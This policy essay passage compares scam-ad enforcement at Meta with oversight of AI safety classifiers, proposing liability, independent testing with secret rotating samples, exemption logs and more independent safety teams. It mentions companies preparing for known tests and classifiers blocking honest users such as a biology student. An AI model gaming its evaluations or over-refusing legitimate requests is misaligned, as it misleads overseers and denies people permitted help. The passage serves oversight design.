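The evidence from advertising best supports financial penalties, mainly because of Taiwan, although Taiwan combined them with other measures. For AI, Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, and Mowshowitz quotes him on this with approval. Both think liability alone is insufficient. It could work for frequent, traceable harms such as fraud, but the law has to require precautions against a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. A rule that punishes only missed attacks would also encourage companies to block too many honest users.

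The evidence also gives some support to outside checks, since regulators and small research groups found scam advertisers that Meta had left active. AI companies are ahead of ad platforms in giving some outsiders access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also credits American and British government testers with improving its safeguards. It has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with employee-like access.

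Dario Amodei's company publishes safety reports that run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He has proposed that the law require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. To estimate how many harmful requests a safety classifier misses, those testers would need a random sample of the requests it allowed, which will be harder to get if the largest customers hold their own records.

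Nobody in the advertising cases published both error rates on a fixed sample, so the effect of doing so in advertising is unknown. Researchers already do something similar for AI models, as in the toxin test. A regular test could give each classifier the same harmless and dangerous requests and report the results separately for fields such as chemistry and medicine. Each result would need a date, because a company can retune a classifier without changing the model.

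An independent body would have to keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise companies could prepare for them, as Meta did for Japanese regulators' searches. The sample of dangerous requests would also have to be fairly large. Even if a classifier stopped every request in a sample of 300, its true miss rate on similar requests could be as high as 1%.

AI companies could log the exemptions they grant from their safeguards, though this is only a proposal. It is worth considering because the public learned of Meta's exemptions only from leaks. A company could record which safeguard it relaxed, for whom, who approved it and when the exemption ends, then let an auditor compare exempt accounts with others. For customers that review their own warnings, the log should also include what they did about the serious ones.

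Setting thresholds outside the revenue team is also untested. Meta's documents give good reason not to let staff responsible for ad growth have a say in enforcement, but Meta disbanded its China team, which suggests that a separate team isn't enough.

Amodei says Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models into alignment, security and safeguards. That gives the safety teams more capacity, but not necessarily the authority to refuse a launch. A safety team would be more independent if executives could overrule its threshold only in writing, with a copy to the embedded evaluators. Product staff should also have a formal way to challenge the threshold, because a team held accountable only for missed attacks has little reason to avoid blocking legitimate users like the biology student.
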